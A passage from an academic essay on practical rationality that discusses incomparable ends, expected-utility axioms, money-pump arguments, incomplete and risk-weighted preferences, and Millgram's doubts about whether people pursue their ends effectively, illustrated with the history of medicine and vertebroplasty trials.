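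Chang, in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, distinguishes three senses in which a choice can be rationally permissible, and argues that parity helps guide choice in a way that incomparability does not. Vera may not notice much difference. Whether her plans are on a par or incomparable, neither is better and they aren't equal, so she can pick either without making a mistake. The formula fails in her case because it requires a number she can't supply. To apply it to her, theorists have to assume completeness, the axiom that for every pair of options, an agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.

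She may also represent her uncertainty by a range, so that any *w* from 1 to 2 seems acceptable. That would leave both plans open and explain her reaction to the better instructor, since 1.4 is well inside the range. Chang argues, with a mathematical proof, that we can't represent parity by giving each item an interval of value instead of an exact one. But even if Chang is right, a range may describe someone who can say only roughly how much her ends matter to her.

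### No ordering at all

Someone who can't compare their ends in a few hard cases can still rank most of them. A stranger case is a man who never ranks any end above another, even roughly. He wants his daughter to recover from pneumonia and to finish the crossword himself, and he has no view about which matters more.

He can still follow the counting principles. He will choose the doctor with the better record if that doctor is no harder to reach. He may also be lucky and have ends that seldom conflict. Rawls saw nothing irrational in disliking deliberation, provided that a person is prepared to accept the consequences. For Rawls, the dislike was irrational only when it led to misadventures that the person would admit he should have thought harder to avoid. This man would have trouble admitting that. If he missed the doctor because he was stuck on the last clue, he would regret that his daughter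 was still ill and be pleased that he had finished the crossword, but he couldn't consider it a bad exchange.

Most of us would say that the father doesn't really love his daughter. If ends are desires in Fehige's sense, this is nearly true by definition. A father who would be overjoyed at her recovery and mildly pleased to finish the crossword wants the first more than the second, so he has an ordering even if he never consults it. To have no ordering, he would need desires whose strengths we couldn't compare at all, and it is hard to imagine what his feelings would be like.

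An agent whose ends have no order is easier to imagine if ends are intentions. An intention to see the doctor about his daughter and an intention to finish the crossword don't come with strengths, so someone could have both without ranking them. If he discovers that he can't do both, he has to drop one to keep his intentions consistent, but dropping either would do. To criticise him for dropping the visit to the doctor, we have to appeal to how much he cares about his daughter or how much she matters.

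## Keeping preferences consistent

Vera couldn't say how much Portuguese mattered to her compared with driving. A decision theorist would ask her which option she preferred in each of several pairs, including some options whose results depended on chance, and use her answers to calculate the comparison as a number. The calculation works only if her preferences meet four conditions, called axioms.

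### The four axioms

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) argues that all four are requirements of rationality. They apply to prospects, which assign a probability to each outcome an option might have. The description of an outcome includes everything the agent cares about.

Completeness requires that, for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A man who can't compare an apple with an orange violates it, and so does Vera if she can't compare her two summers.

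Transitivity covers indifference as well as preference. Anyone who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, must rank X at least as high as Z, so the axiom rules out more than cycles like that of the woman with three flats. Suppose a coffee drinker cares only about taste. He can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so he is indifferent between the options in each pair. But he can tell one lump from three, and he prefers three. His preferences violate transitivity even though they don't run in a circle.

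According to continuity, if you prefer X to Y and Y to Z, then you prefer some gamble between X and Z to Y, and you prefer Y to some other gamble between them. You violate it if you prefer two chocolate bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any chance of death, however small, to get the second bar.

Independence requires that if you prefer X to Y, you also prefer a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X. Someone violates independence if they prefer a week in Rome to a week in Paris, but prefer a raffle ticket for the Paris trip to a ticket for the Rome trip with the same chance of winning.

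### What the theorem proves

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known representation theorem. They took the probabilities as given and showed that if an agent's preferences over prospects satisfy the four axioms, we can assign a utility to each outcome so that she prefers one prospect to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility.

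Vera's case shows how the proof works. Her best outcome is to pass the driving test and learn Portuguese, and her worst is to do neither. We can assign these utilities of 1 and 0. She then chooses between Portuguese alone, for certain, and a gamble with probability *p* of achieving both ends and 1 − *p* of achieving neither. She prefers the gamble when *p* is close to 1 and Portuguese alone when *p* is close to 0. Given the other axioms, continuity guarantees that some value of *p* in between leaves her indifferent. If that value is 0.6, Portuguese alone has utility 0.6. We can suppose that the same method gives driving alone a utility of 0.4.

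Independence then lets us replace any outcome in a prospect with the gamble she considers equally good. An even chance of Portuguese alone or driving alone becomes a gamble with a 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5 chance of achieving both ends. We can turn every prospect into a gamble of this kind. The gamble's chance of success is the prospect's expected utility, and she prefers prospects with higher expected utility.

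The utilities are unique only up to a positive linear transformation, which means we can multiply them all by the same positive number and add the same constant to each. So 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1 could equally well be 10, 30, 40 and 60. It therefore makes no sense to say that one outcome has twice the utility of another, but ratios of *differences* stay the same. On either scale, learning Portuguese improves on achieving neither end by 1.5 times as much as passing the test does. This ratio is the weight Vera was missing, and since it is above 1.4, she should go to Lisbon.

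But she gets this answer only because we assumed she can compare all these gambles. The theorem describes people who satisfy the axioms, but we need another argument to show that anyone has to satisfy them.

### Three swaps for three dollars

Suppose another coffee drinker also has a sweet tooth but is trying to cut down on sugar. When he can't taste the difference, he prefers less sugar, so he prefers one lump (A) to two (B), and two to three (C). But he can taste the difference between one and three, and he prefers three, so his preferences are cyclic.

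Suppose a man has cup A but prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B. A waiter offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging $1 each time. The man accepts each offer because he prefers the new cup. After three swaps, he has the cup he started with and is $3 poorer. This is called a money pump, and the waiter can repeat it.

The story assumes that the man's preferences stay the same throughout. If he stopped liking sweet coffee after the first swap, he would only have changed his mind. The story also assumes that he is willing to pay to swap. A dollar may be too much, but if he prefers one cup to another, there should be some small amount he would pay for it.

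He must also fail to think ahead. If he knows all three offers in advance, he can see that after accepting the second he would accept the third and end up with A, less the money he had paid. He prefers C to that, so he stops after the first swap and keeps C, which he prefers to the cup he started with.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) arranges the offers so that thinking ahead doesn't help. The waiter first offers to leave the man alone with A for $1. If he refuses, the waiter will offer a free swap of A for B, and if he refuses that, a free swap of A for C. The man reasons backwards from the last offer, where he would take C because he prefers it to A. So at the second offer he would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first offer he is therefore choosing between paying $1 to keep A and ending up with B. If he prefers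 A to B by more than a dollar, he pays, although he could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

Earlier pumps of this kind assumed that the agent would still trust himself to choose rationally after he had chosen irrationally. This version doesn't need that assumption, because the choice he makes by reasoning backwards ends the encounter at once.

He could still avoid the money pump by resolving to refuse all three offers and sticking to it. Gustafsson thinks this is hard to defend. When the waiter offers C for free, the man prefers it, and his preferences are supposed to cover everything he cares about, including any pride in keeping resolutions. If he refuses anyway, he chooses what he likes less. If the resolution changes his preferences so that he no longer wants C, he avoids the pump only because his preferences are no longer cyclic.

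### Who has to mind the loss

The last assumption is that losing money matters to the agent. Gustafsson says that freely losing money isn't irrational if you don't prefer having more of it. The waiter therefore has to take something the agent values. The Zen monk, who wants nothing, could hand over three dollars without losing anything he cared about.

So the pump relies on the premise that it is irrational to knowingly give up something you value for what you could have kept for free. That is a principle about pursuing one's ends effectively. Someone who accepts it has a good reason to avoid cyclic preferences, which could make him frustrate his own ends. Someone who rejects it can lose money to the waiter without accepting that anything has gone wrong. The minimiser, who always takes the option she ranks lower, shows this most clearly. If she values money, she will give it to anyone who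 asks, even if her preferences satisfy all four axioms, because consistent preferences protect people from such losses only if they choose by them.

The reply to resolute choice, that the coffee drinker chooses what he likes less, relies on a similar premise. It is a criticism only if he ought to choose what he prefers.

It is also unclear whether the loss is what's wrong with cyclic preferences or only a sign of what's wrong. Few waiters behave like this, and the man could always change cafés. Gustafsson thinks the rarity of money pumps is irrelevant because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on the situation he happens to be in. He isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to do harm, so we still need to know what fault the pump is a sign of.

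Another of his examples makes this harder to answer. Someone offers you an endless series of dollars, one at a time. You can stop whenever you like and keep what you have, but if you never stop, you must return it all and pay an extra dollar. Each new dollar is attractive, so even someone with perfectly good preferences might seem bound to accept every offer and lose. Gustafsson answers that if she foresaw accepting all the later offers, she would refuse the first. He concedes that she can't avoid missing a certain gain, because wherever she stops, she could have had more by stopping later. He therefore treats being exploited as a sign of irrationality, but doesn't treat missing a gain as one. Yet if being exploited were bad only because it frustrates one's ends, missing a dollar should be as bad as losing one.

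Another complaint against cyclic preferences doesn't involve a waiter or money. If the man is offered all three cups and can take one for free, he will prefer another that he could have had, whichever he takes. This is a more direct sign that something is wrong, but it still troubles only someone who minds passing up what he prefers.

### Whether consistency is part of having preferences

James Dreier, who argued that no extra desire could get Ann to take her tablet, also suggested that being consistent is part of having preferences at all, so an agent with inconsistent attitudes would not have preferences. If he is right, consistency doesn't need to be justified by the means-end principle.

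The simplest inconsistency would be to prefer tea to coffee and coffee to tea at the same time. Nobody can do this on the usual definition, which says that you prefer X to Y if you rank X at least as high as Y and do not rank Y at least as high as X.

The claim that the agent has no preferences is less plausible for longer cycles. The woman comparing three flats may prefer one flat to another whenever it is better in at least two respects out of light, size and rent. The first flat beats the second on light and rent, the second beats the third on light and size, and the third beats the first on size and rent. Her rule is easy to understand and she can explain each preference, so it would be odd to tell her that she has no preferences about flats. A committee that votes by majority can end up with cyclic preferences in the same way.

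Dreier's suggestion is more convincing when applied to a person's preferences as a whole. If nearly all of her preferences were cyclic, we would struggle to say what she wanted. But that supports only a general tendency towards consistency, and it supports some axioms much better than others. For example, someone who won't accept any risk of death for a second chocolate bar violates continuity, but we still know exactly what he prefers.

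### Maurice and the mountains

So far we have assumed that we know when two options are the same. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, gave an example in which the only difficulty is telling whether they are. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering.

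His preferences look cyclic, but he can say that staying at home is two different options, because it is merely restful when the alternative is Rome and cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. He can then rank all four options without a cycle: the restful stay first, then Rome, then mountaineering, and the cowardly stay last.

But anyone can redescribe outcomes this way. The coffee drinker can say that a one-lump cup he chose over a two-lump cup is a different outcome from a one-lump cup he refused to swap for a three-lump one. If he can describe outcomes as finely as he likes, no pattern of choices will violate the transitivity axiom.

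Broome proposed that we should distinguish two outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice may distinguish his two stays at home because it is reasonable to care about cowardice, but the coffee drinker should not distinguish his cups, because the difference is not worth caring about. This preserves the axiom but creates a problem for anyone who thinks, as many followers of Hume do, that reason requires consistency and leaves people free to care about whatever they like. They must decide which differences a rational person may care about before they can say what consistency requires.

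*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) defends the moderate Humean. It argues that decision theory assumes the description of a choice already captures what is relevant to the agent, and does not address whether that description is legitimate. On this view, if Maurice cares about cowardice, we should describe his options accordingly, whether or not he *should* care about it.

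This is a reasonable defence if we can find out what people care about without relying only on their choices. If the coffee drinker admits that he doesn't care which cups he turned down, and shows no sign of caring, we can judge his preferences under a description that leaves this out. But we can't do so if his preferences are just his dispositions to choose. Hubin makes this point with a spa that charges a dollar to enter any room. Arnold pays to sit in the Jacuzzi, then pays for the sauna, then for the swimming pool, and then for the Jacuzzi again. He has spent three dollars to get back to where he started, but he has had a pleasant evening. Similarly, a man who pays to swap three cups might want to hold each of them for a while, and his behaviour alone can't rule this out.

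Even with evidence of what people care about, it can be hard to say which concerns are reasonable. A mother has one sweet and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either. The economist Mark Machina used this example to argue that people may reasonably care about possibilities that are no longer open, since after the coin lands heads she prefers to give Abigail the sweet. Gustafsson answers that she cares about fairness, and that getting the sweet fairly is a different outcome from getting it unfairly. But he won't let a victim of a money pump count "being money-pumped" as part of an outcome, because he thinks it is irrational to care about that for its own sake. Most people would probably agree with him about both, but these are judgements about what is worth caring about, and they don't follow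 from the axioms.

### Preferences with gaps

Vera seems unable to compare her two summers. Even when a better driving instructor became available, she found it just as hard to choose between Lisbon and home. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) examined examples of this kind in *Small amendment arguments* and concluded that they need not reveal any problem for rational choice. They suggest that there may be a problem only if the agent's preferences are complete. If Vera were indifferent between Lisbon and home, and also between Lisbon and the improved version of home, then preferring the improved version to the original would violate transitivity. That preference doesn't violate transitivity if she merely can't compare Lisbon with either version of home.

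But someone could exploit her. Suppose she has booked the summer at home. A travel agent offers to swap it for Lisbon, and since she doesn't prefer home, she may accept. He then offers to swap Lisbon back for home if she pays a $10 fee. The fee is too small to make her prefer Lisbon, so she may accept again, which leaves her with her original booking and $10 less.

This pump allows her to lose money but doesn't force her to, and the agent may be left having merely sold her a trip to Lisbon. Gustafsson therefore devised another, in which the agent makes up to four offers and stops as soon as she accepts one:

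1. Pay $10 and keep the summer at home.
2. Pay $20 and keep the summer at home.
3. Swap to Lisbon at no charge.
4. Swap to Lisbon and pay $10.

If she refuses all four offers, she stays at home and pays nothing. At the fourth offer she has no preference either way, so she might accept it and pay $10 for Lisbon. The third offer is a free trip to Lisbon. If she refuses it, she might end up with something worse, and she can't end up with anything she prefers. Gustafsson argues that she should therefore accept the third offer as a precaution. That means that at the second offer she would be choosing between the free trip and paying $20 to stay at home, and again she might choose either. So if she refuses the first offer, she might end up paying $20 to stay at home, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to paying $10 to stay at home. As the same precaution, she accepts the first offer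 and pays $10 for what she already had.

The obvious response is that she should refuse all four offers. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a policy that would let her do so: never choose an option you like less than one you have already turned down. At the second offer, she has already turned down paying $10 to stay at home, so she won't pay $20. At the fourth, she has already turned down a free offer of Lisbon, so she won't pay $10 for it. She can therefore refuse every offer without risking a loss.

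Gustafsson considers a similar rule: stick to your plan unless you prefer to depart from it. He accepts that his argument would fail if rationality *required* people to follow this rule, but he doubts that it does. By the fourth offer, the free trip is no longer available, and the earlier refusal is a sunk cost. He can't see why it would then be irrational to pay for Lisbon.

He may be right about that, but Vera doesn't need it to be irrational. If she knows that she will follow Thornley's policy, she has nothing to take precautions against. Gustafsson replies that a choice's rationality can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later. But he allows that it can depend on what she *expects* to do, and Vera expects to refuse. The policy also never requires her to choose something she likes less than the alternative, since she has no preference between the options that remain. The coffee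 drinker, by contrast, would have to turn down the three-lump cup when he preferred it to the one in his hand to escape his money pump by the same policy.

An agent might want more from a policy than avoiding losses. *Why Not Subagents?* claims that an agent who avoids sequences of choices that leave it worse off than it could have been must maximise utility. Suppose Vera gives equal authority to two sets of weights. In one, Portuguese matters as much as driving, and in the other it matters twice as much. If she refuses any trade that looks worse on either set, she will refuse to swap a summer at home for one in Lisbon. She then misses out if anyone holding Lisbon was going to be offered a summer at home plus $10. But a reply to the claim points out that an agent with incomplete preferences could follow other rules. If Vera knew about the later offer, she could take Lisbon to get it.

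In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen proposes a rule for choosing over time that is meant to keep an agent with incomplete preferences from accepting a certain loss or passing up a certain gain. He calls an agent that never does either opportunistic. This is a more demanding standard than being unexploitable, which requires only that the agent's preferences never compel it to accept a certain loss. One commenter objected that an agent following the rule picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as if its preferences were complete.

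Even if so, Vera's preferences needn't be complete. Two women with her preferences could pick different plans without either making a mistake. Once Vera has chosen Lisbon, she may behave like someone who preferred it all along, although she never did. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) draw on Thornley's and Petersen's replies and discuss a weaker requirement than completeness, that an agent's preferences could be extended to a coherent whole. Vera's preferences meet this requirement, because we could fill the gaps in several ways without contradicting anything she prefers now. The coffee drinker's preferences don't meet it, because any ordering of the three cups contradicts one of them.

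Assuming that preferences are complete can also make a sensible person look careless. If Vera has to choose between her summers repeatedly, she may answer differently each time. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises this problem for the data that developers use to align AI systems with human values. The people who provide these data usually have to prefer one of two alternatives, so when the alternatives aren't comparable, a fully rational person can appear to have only limited rationality.

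We could give Vera complete preferences by using a looser rule, but then they might not be transitive. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) studies formal models in which preferences can lack either property or both. Suppose a woman thinks the chance of rain is somewhere between 40 and 60 per cent. On a strict rule, she ranks one bet at least as high as another only if it does at least as well at every chance in that range. Her preferences are then transitive, but she can't compare $10 on rain with $10 on no rain. On a permissive rule, the bet only has to do at least as well at *some* chance in the range. Now she can compare any two bets. But she ranks $9 on rain at least as high as $10 on no rain, because it does better if the chance of rain is 60 per cent. She also ranks $10 on no rain at least as high as $10 on rain, because it does better if the chance is 40 per cent.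 Transitivity would then require her to rank $9 on rain at least as high as $10 on rain, even though it does worse at every chance in the range.

The case for the other axioms depends partly on this dispute. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and for the version of independence that the theorem needs both assume completeness. Without that assumption, he can still condemn cyclic preferences and patterns like that of the man who cares only about taste. Since that man is indifferent between one lump and two, he prefers one lump to two lumps less a cent. By the same reasoning, he prefers two lumps less a cent to three lumps less two cents. If he would give more than two cents to have three lumps instead of one, he prefers three lumps less two cents to one lump, and his preferences are cyclic. But condemning these patterns is not enough to show that a rational agent must maximise expected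 utility.

### The Allais choices

Independence has faced the best-known counterexample. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that we can describe as lotteries with a hundred tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Lottery 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Lottery 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
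| Lottery 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer lottery 1 to lottery 2, because it makes them millionaires for certain. They also prefer lottery 4 to lottery 3, because its prize is much bigger and its 10 per cent chance of winning is hardly worse than 11 per cent. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in lotteries 1 and 2, and the same in lotteries 3 and 4. If we ignore those tickets, the two choices are identical.

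No assignment of utilities fits both preferences. Preferring lottery 1 to lottery 2 requires 0.11 · *u*($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 · *u*($5 million) + 0.01 · *u*($0). Preferring lottery 4 to lottery 3 requires 0.11 · *u*($1 million) to be less than that sum.

One defence is to describe the outcomes more finely, as Maurice did. Winning nothing in lottery 2 means having passed up a certain million, and regret might make that outcome worse than winning nothing in lottery 4. But someone might choose the same way without expecting any regret, only because she wants to be sure of a good result.

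The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory for such a person in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). To credences and utilities she added a function *r*, which represents how much weight the agent gives to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. For a lottery with three prizes, the risk-weighted expected utility is

*u*(worst) + *r*(chance of at least the middle prize) · [*u*(middle) − *u*(worst)] + *r*(chance of the best prize) · [*u*(best) − *u*(middle)].

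If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might have *r*(*p*) = *p*², which gives less weight to improvements that she isn't sure to get. Let the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2. Lottery 1 scores 1, and lottery 2 scores 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901. Lottery 3 scores 0.11² = 0.0121, and lottery 4 scores 0.10² × 2 = 0.02. She prefers lottery 1 to lottery 2 and lottery 4 to lottery 3, as many people do. With the same utilities, lottery 2 has a higher ordinary expected utility than lottery 1, 1.09 compared with 1.

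Gustafsson replies with another money pump. Suppose a fair coin will give this agent lottery 3 on heads and lottery 2 on tails. She knows that after the toss, a dealer will offer to swap lottery 3 for lottery 4, or lottery 2 for lottery 1, for $2. She will accept in either case. So before the toss she effectively faces an even chance of lottery 4 or lottery 1, less $2, which gives her a 5 per cent chance of $5 million, a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and a 45 per cent chance of nothing. An even chance of lottery 3 or lottery 2 gives her the same chances, so the swaps only lose her $2. If the dealer offers beforehand to go away for $1, she should pay him, although she could have kept her original gamble without paying anything by refusing to swap.

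He uses the same pump against a pattern of preferences that Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist, described. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". They dislike not knowing the odds. In each pair, the two bets pay the same if the ball is yellow, so these preferences violate independence in the same way.

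Buchak and others object that the agent can't ensure at the start that she will refuse to swap, because she can't control what she will choose after the toss. Given that, paying the dealer $1 is the best she can do. Gustafsson agrees that the payment is sensible but faults the preferences that make it sensible.

Gustafsson reports a more fundamental objection from Johanna Thoma, who distinguishes two standards for judging whether an agent pursues her ends well. On the first, the agent should at each moment aim for the prospect she then prefers among those still open. On the second, she should do well by her preferences over the prospects that were open at the start. The money-pump argument relies on both standards, because reasoning backwards makes sense on the first and the complaint that she paid for what she could have kept makes sense on the second. Either standard would be a complete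 account of serving one's ends, but they conflict for anyone who violates independence. Gustafsson answers that they never conflict for someone who maximises expected utility, so an agent who is forced to break one of them is irrational.

That answer works only if we already accept both standards. Someone who accepts just the first can say that she chose the best prospect open to her every time. She takes the means to her ends, ranks those ends, and minds losing money. She disputes how to weigh a small chance of disaster against a larger chance of gain, and the idea of pursuing one's ends effectively doesn't seem to settle that.

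## How far people follow the three principles

The smoker, the minimiser and the coffee drinker are invented examples, each made up to break a particular principle, so they don't show whether real people follow the three principles nearly all the time or hardly ever. This matters to anyone who thinks an agent must follow them at least roughly, because if ordinary people rarely do, either that view is wrong or ordinary people are not agents.

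Elijah Millgram doubts that people are any good at taking effective means to their ends, or try very hard to be. In *Practical Nihilism* he makes a case that there is no such thing as rationally figuring out what to do. Philosophers are more familiar with error theory, which holds that there are no facts about what is valuable or what anyone should do. An error theorist can allow that people are clever at getting what they want, which Millgram doubts.

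He has a reason for presenting the extreme view besides winning converts to it. He notes that Aristotle defended the principle of non-contradiction against someone who affirms every contradiction. Thoughtful critics of the principle affirm only a few, but the extreme opponent made their problem easier to see.

Millgram's view would also undermine Korsgaard's argument that anyone who accepts the means-end principle should accept further requirements too. As Millgram points out, Korsgaard thinks a nihilist can reject the means-end principle on any grounds that its defenders use to reject Kant's further requirements. She concludes that we should side with Kant, because she assumes that nobody could be a nihilist in practice. If somebody could, her argument is incomplete.

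### Sex, death and medicine

Millgram gives an example of reasoning that our ancestors did not act on, even though people knew that childbirth was dangerous. A woman thinks that sex could kill her and that she doesn't want to die, so she decides not to have sex. A man who doesn't want to kill her reasons the same way. In nineteenth-century England, 0.5 to 0.75 per cent of births outside the lying-in hospitals killed the mother. Millgram multiplies this by family size and estimates that a woman had a 3 to 5 per cent chance of dying this way. In earlier centuries the rate may have been 1.25 per cent per birth, or about 7 per cent over six births.

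This example is weak because the woman may also have wanted sex or children, and someone who accepts a half per cent risk of death to have a child can be pursuing her ends well. Natural selection presumably favoured people who could work out how to find food, even if it may also have favoured people who ignored this particular argument.

Medicine is a better example. Doctors wanted their patients to recover, but for most of medicine's history they gave them treatments that did nothing or did harm. The rules for gathering drugs could also be elaborate. *Practical Nihilism* quotes instructions, recorded by the Greek botanist Theophrastus, for drawing a sword three times round a mandrake and then cutting it while facing west. Anyone digging up black hellebore was supposed to watch for eagles, because if one came near, the digger would supposedly die within the year. People could easily have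 tested whether the sword mattered by gathering mandrake without it.

In *Bad Medicine* (2007), the historian David Wootton asked why doctors believed for centuries in therapies that didn't work. His explanations include the placebo effect, pressure to conform, resistance to statistics, and people's attachment to skills they worked hard to learn. Millgram thinks these factors could have had such an effect only because doctors didn't care enough about whether their treatments worked to look closely, even when they cared a great deal about their patients.

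Millgram then extends his argument beyond medicine, which he says is one of the few fields in which people have learned to count their successes and failures, perhaps because deaths are easy to count. When they counted, they found that they had been ineffective, even though they had been very sure of themselves. In most other fields nobody has counted. We can't even say clearly what education is supposed to achieve, so we don't know how to measure it. When Millgram makes this argument, people tend to reply by listing things they do that obviously work. He thinks that, apart from personal hygiene, which public-health campaigns taught us, the things they list are like the old remedies, in that people believe they work but no one has really checked.

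Institutions seem to follow the principles no better than individuals do. Millgram has sat in the meetings where university administrators plan pointless orientation days, and thinks the cynical explanation, that they are reasoning very effectively towards their real goal of looking busy, is seldom true.

His argument concerns elaborate problems that are too new for natural selection to have solved. He doesn't deny that people can lift a cup to their lips, since evolution has had millions of years to refine movements like that, as well as some routine social skills.

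Many ordinary tasks fall somewhere in between. A carpenter knows by the evening whether the chair holds, and a cook knows whether the bread has risen, so neither needs a controlled trial. People collect statistics when results are slow, or when the outcome would often have been the same whatever they did. So we should expect the fields with statistics to be the ones where unaided judgement does worst. Millgram is right that we have no grounds for confidence about schools or management, but it doesn't follow that most of what people do in a day is as useless as bloodletting.

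### Bone cement

Millgram thinks modern doctors still have the old fault. His example is vertebroplasty, in which a doctor injects bone cement into a fractured vertebra to relieve pain. French doctors developed the procedure, according to *Vertebroplasty and kyphoplasty* (Hasserius, Ohlin and Karlsson, 2010). The first report, in 1987, concerned vertebrae affected by a tumour, and a 1989 report described its use on fractures caused by osteoporosis. According to *Predictive Factors for Sustained Pain after (sub)acute Osteoporotic Vertebral Fractures*, its use spread based on preliminary observational studies. Nobody published a placebo-controlled trial until 2009, when two appeared in the same issue of the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

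Rachelle Buchbinder led one of them. Her team's plan, *Efficacy and safety of vertebroplasty for treatment of painful osteoporotic vertebral fractures*, called the treatment "promising but as yet unproven". Two of the earlier studies had compared volunteers who accepted the treatment with those who refused it, and the two groups might have differed in other ways. Buchbinder hoped to enrol 200 patients but enrolled 78, all over 50, with painful fractures less than a year old. According to *Analysis of the most influential publications on vertebral augmentation*, her team randomly assigned them to receive cement or a sham procedure. The sham was the same until the needle reached the bone, and then the doctor tapped gently to imitate the rest. The team measured pain, physical functioning and quality of life after a week and after one, three and six months. The cement had no significant advantage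 on any measure at any of these times.

David Kallmes's trial compared cement with a simulated procedure in 131 patients and also found no significant benefit. In the trial's plan, *INvestigational Vertebroplasty Efficacy and Safety Trial (INVEST)*, Gray, Jarvik and colleagues (2007) had suggested that patients might have felt better because of a placebo effect or the local anaesthetic that doctors place on the bone. In both trials, the patients who got no cement also improved. A surgeon who saw only his own patients would therefore have seen them improve without being able to tell that the cement made no difference.

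Many specialists did not accept the results. *Practical Nihilism* describes spine surgeons who said at a conference that they had seen the treatment relieve pain in patient after patient.

But they had a better objection. Clark, Bird and colleagues (2015), in *Vertebroplasty for acute painful osteoporotic fractures (VAPOUR)*, pointed out that most of the fractures in the 2009 trials were well over six weeks old, so the trials provided little evidence about fresh ones. Firanescu, Lohle and colleagues (2011), in *A randomised sham controlled trial of vertebroplasty*, were responding to conflicting evidence. An earlier trial, VERTOS II, had found effective pain relief, but its patients knew which treatment they were getting. Both teams ran new trials with a sham procedure. The patient and dose details below come from *Early Vertebroplasty for Severely Painful Acute Osteoporotic Compression Fractures*,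 which also lists a fifth, smaller trial of 46 patients.

| Trial | Patients | Average age of fracture | Average cement per fracture | Less pain than with sham? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchbinder | 78 | 12 weeks | 2.8 ml | No |
| Kallmes | 131 | 18 weeks | 2.6 ml | No |
| VERTOS IV | 180 | 6 weeks | 5.1 ml | No |
| VAPOUR | 120 | 2.6 weeks | 7.5 ml | Yes |

In VAPOUR, 44 per cent of the patients who received cement rated their pain below 4 out of 10 after two weeks, compared with 21 per cent of the others. The treatment may therefore help some people if they get it early, although VAPOUR also used far more cement, and one positive trial could be due to chance. A 2025 meta-analysis, *Efficacy of Percutaneous Vertebroplasty Versus Placebo and Conservative Treatment*, pooled 15 randomised trials and found that vertebroplasty reduced pain by 0.68 standard deviations in the first month and by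 0.59 after six months or more. But these figures combine comparisons with a sham and with ordinary care, and patients who know they had the real treatment may report less pain for that reason alone.

Doctors used this procedure for twenty years before anyone tested it properly, and some then ignored the tests, which supports Millgram. But other doctors cared very much about whether their means worked. They doubted the procedure, went to great trouble to test it, argued about which patients the tests had left out, and tested those too. After five sham-controlled trials, it is still uncertain whether the procedure works, so some of the earlier ignorance probably came from the difficulty of the question.

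### Bad at it, or indifferent to it

Perhaps the old doctors did nothing irrational and, like the man who mistook petrol for gin, merely had false beliefs. They intended to cure their patients, believed that bleeding was necessary, and bled them, as the means-end principle requires.

Millgram rejects this defence with a comparison to arithmetic. Suppose a boy thinks seven plus five is eleven, but carries digits correctly. To add 17 and 25, he writes down 1, carries 1 and gets 41. His mistaken belief explains his answer, but nobody would say he had a special kind of arithmetical reason for it, and anyone who developed a theory of such reasons would be a crackpot. Millgram thinks it is just as odd to say that a doctor had one kind of reason to bleed his patient, because he believed it would help, but lacked another kind, because it wouldn't.

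He may be right about reasons, but a teacher would still want to know whether the boy had misremembered seven plus five or forgotten to carry, since the two mistakes need different lessons. Similarly, a doctor who bleeds a patient believing it will save her makes a different mistake from one who knows the cure but doesn't use it. Nearly all of Millgram's historical evidence is about the first doctor's kind of mistake, but the means-end principle concerns only the second's.

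His charge of indifference is more serious than the charge of false belief. Someone who wants a patient to live but doesn't care whether the medicine works does seem to be neglecting their end, even if they do everything they believe necessary. But their fault is closer to breaking another of the principles Rawls listed, which tells us to acquire reasonable beliefs about our ends.

To tell indifference from lack of skill, we can look at what people do when checking is easy or when a mistake will cost them money. Investment managers have a strong incentive to find effective means, yet Millgram has heard that being right about 60 per cent of the time, consistently, counts as very good. He infers that if these people care about what works, they must be very bad at noticing facts that would make their plans fail. So on his own account, people can try hard to find effective means and often fail.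 The surgeons who kept using cement after 2009 are better evidence of indifference, though some may have trusted their own experience too much.

Indifference to whether a plan would work is sometimes sensible. Millgram suggests that people often adopt a distant goal for some purpose other than reaching it. A man who procrastinates may draw up a five-year plan to get himself to his desk this morning. He expects to abandon it long before the fifth year, so he has no need to check whether the later steps would work. He wanted a productive morning, so he isn't failing to pursue an end. This can't explain the doctors' indifference, because they did want their patients to live.

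None of this would show that people are free to ignore effectiveness. Children who add badly are still making mistakes, even if everyone in their class does the same. When Millgram calls the old doctors ineffective, he judges them by a standard they failed to meet, and he gives no reason to think the standard didn't apply to them. To conclude that it didn't, he would need to connect what people do with what they ought to do.

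### Rules and accepted practice

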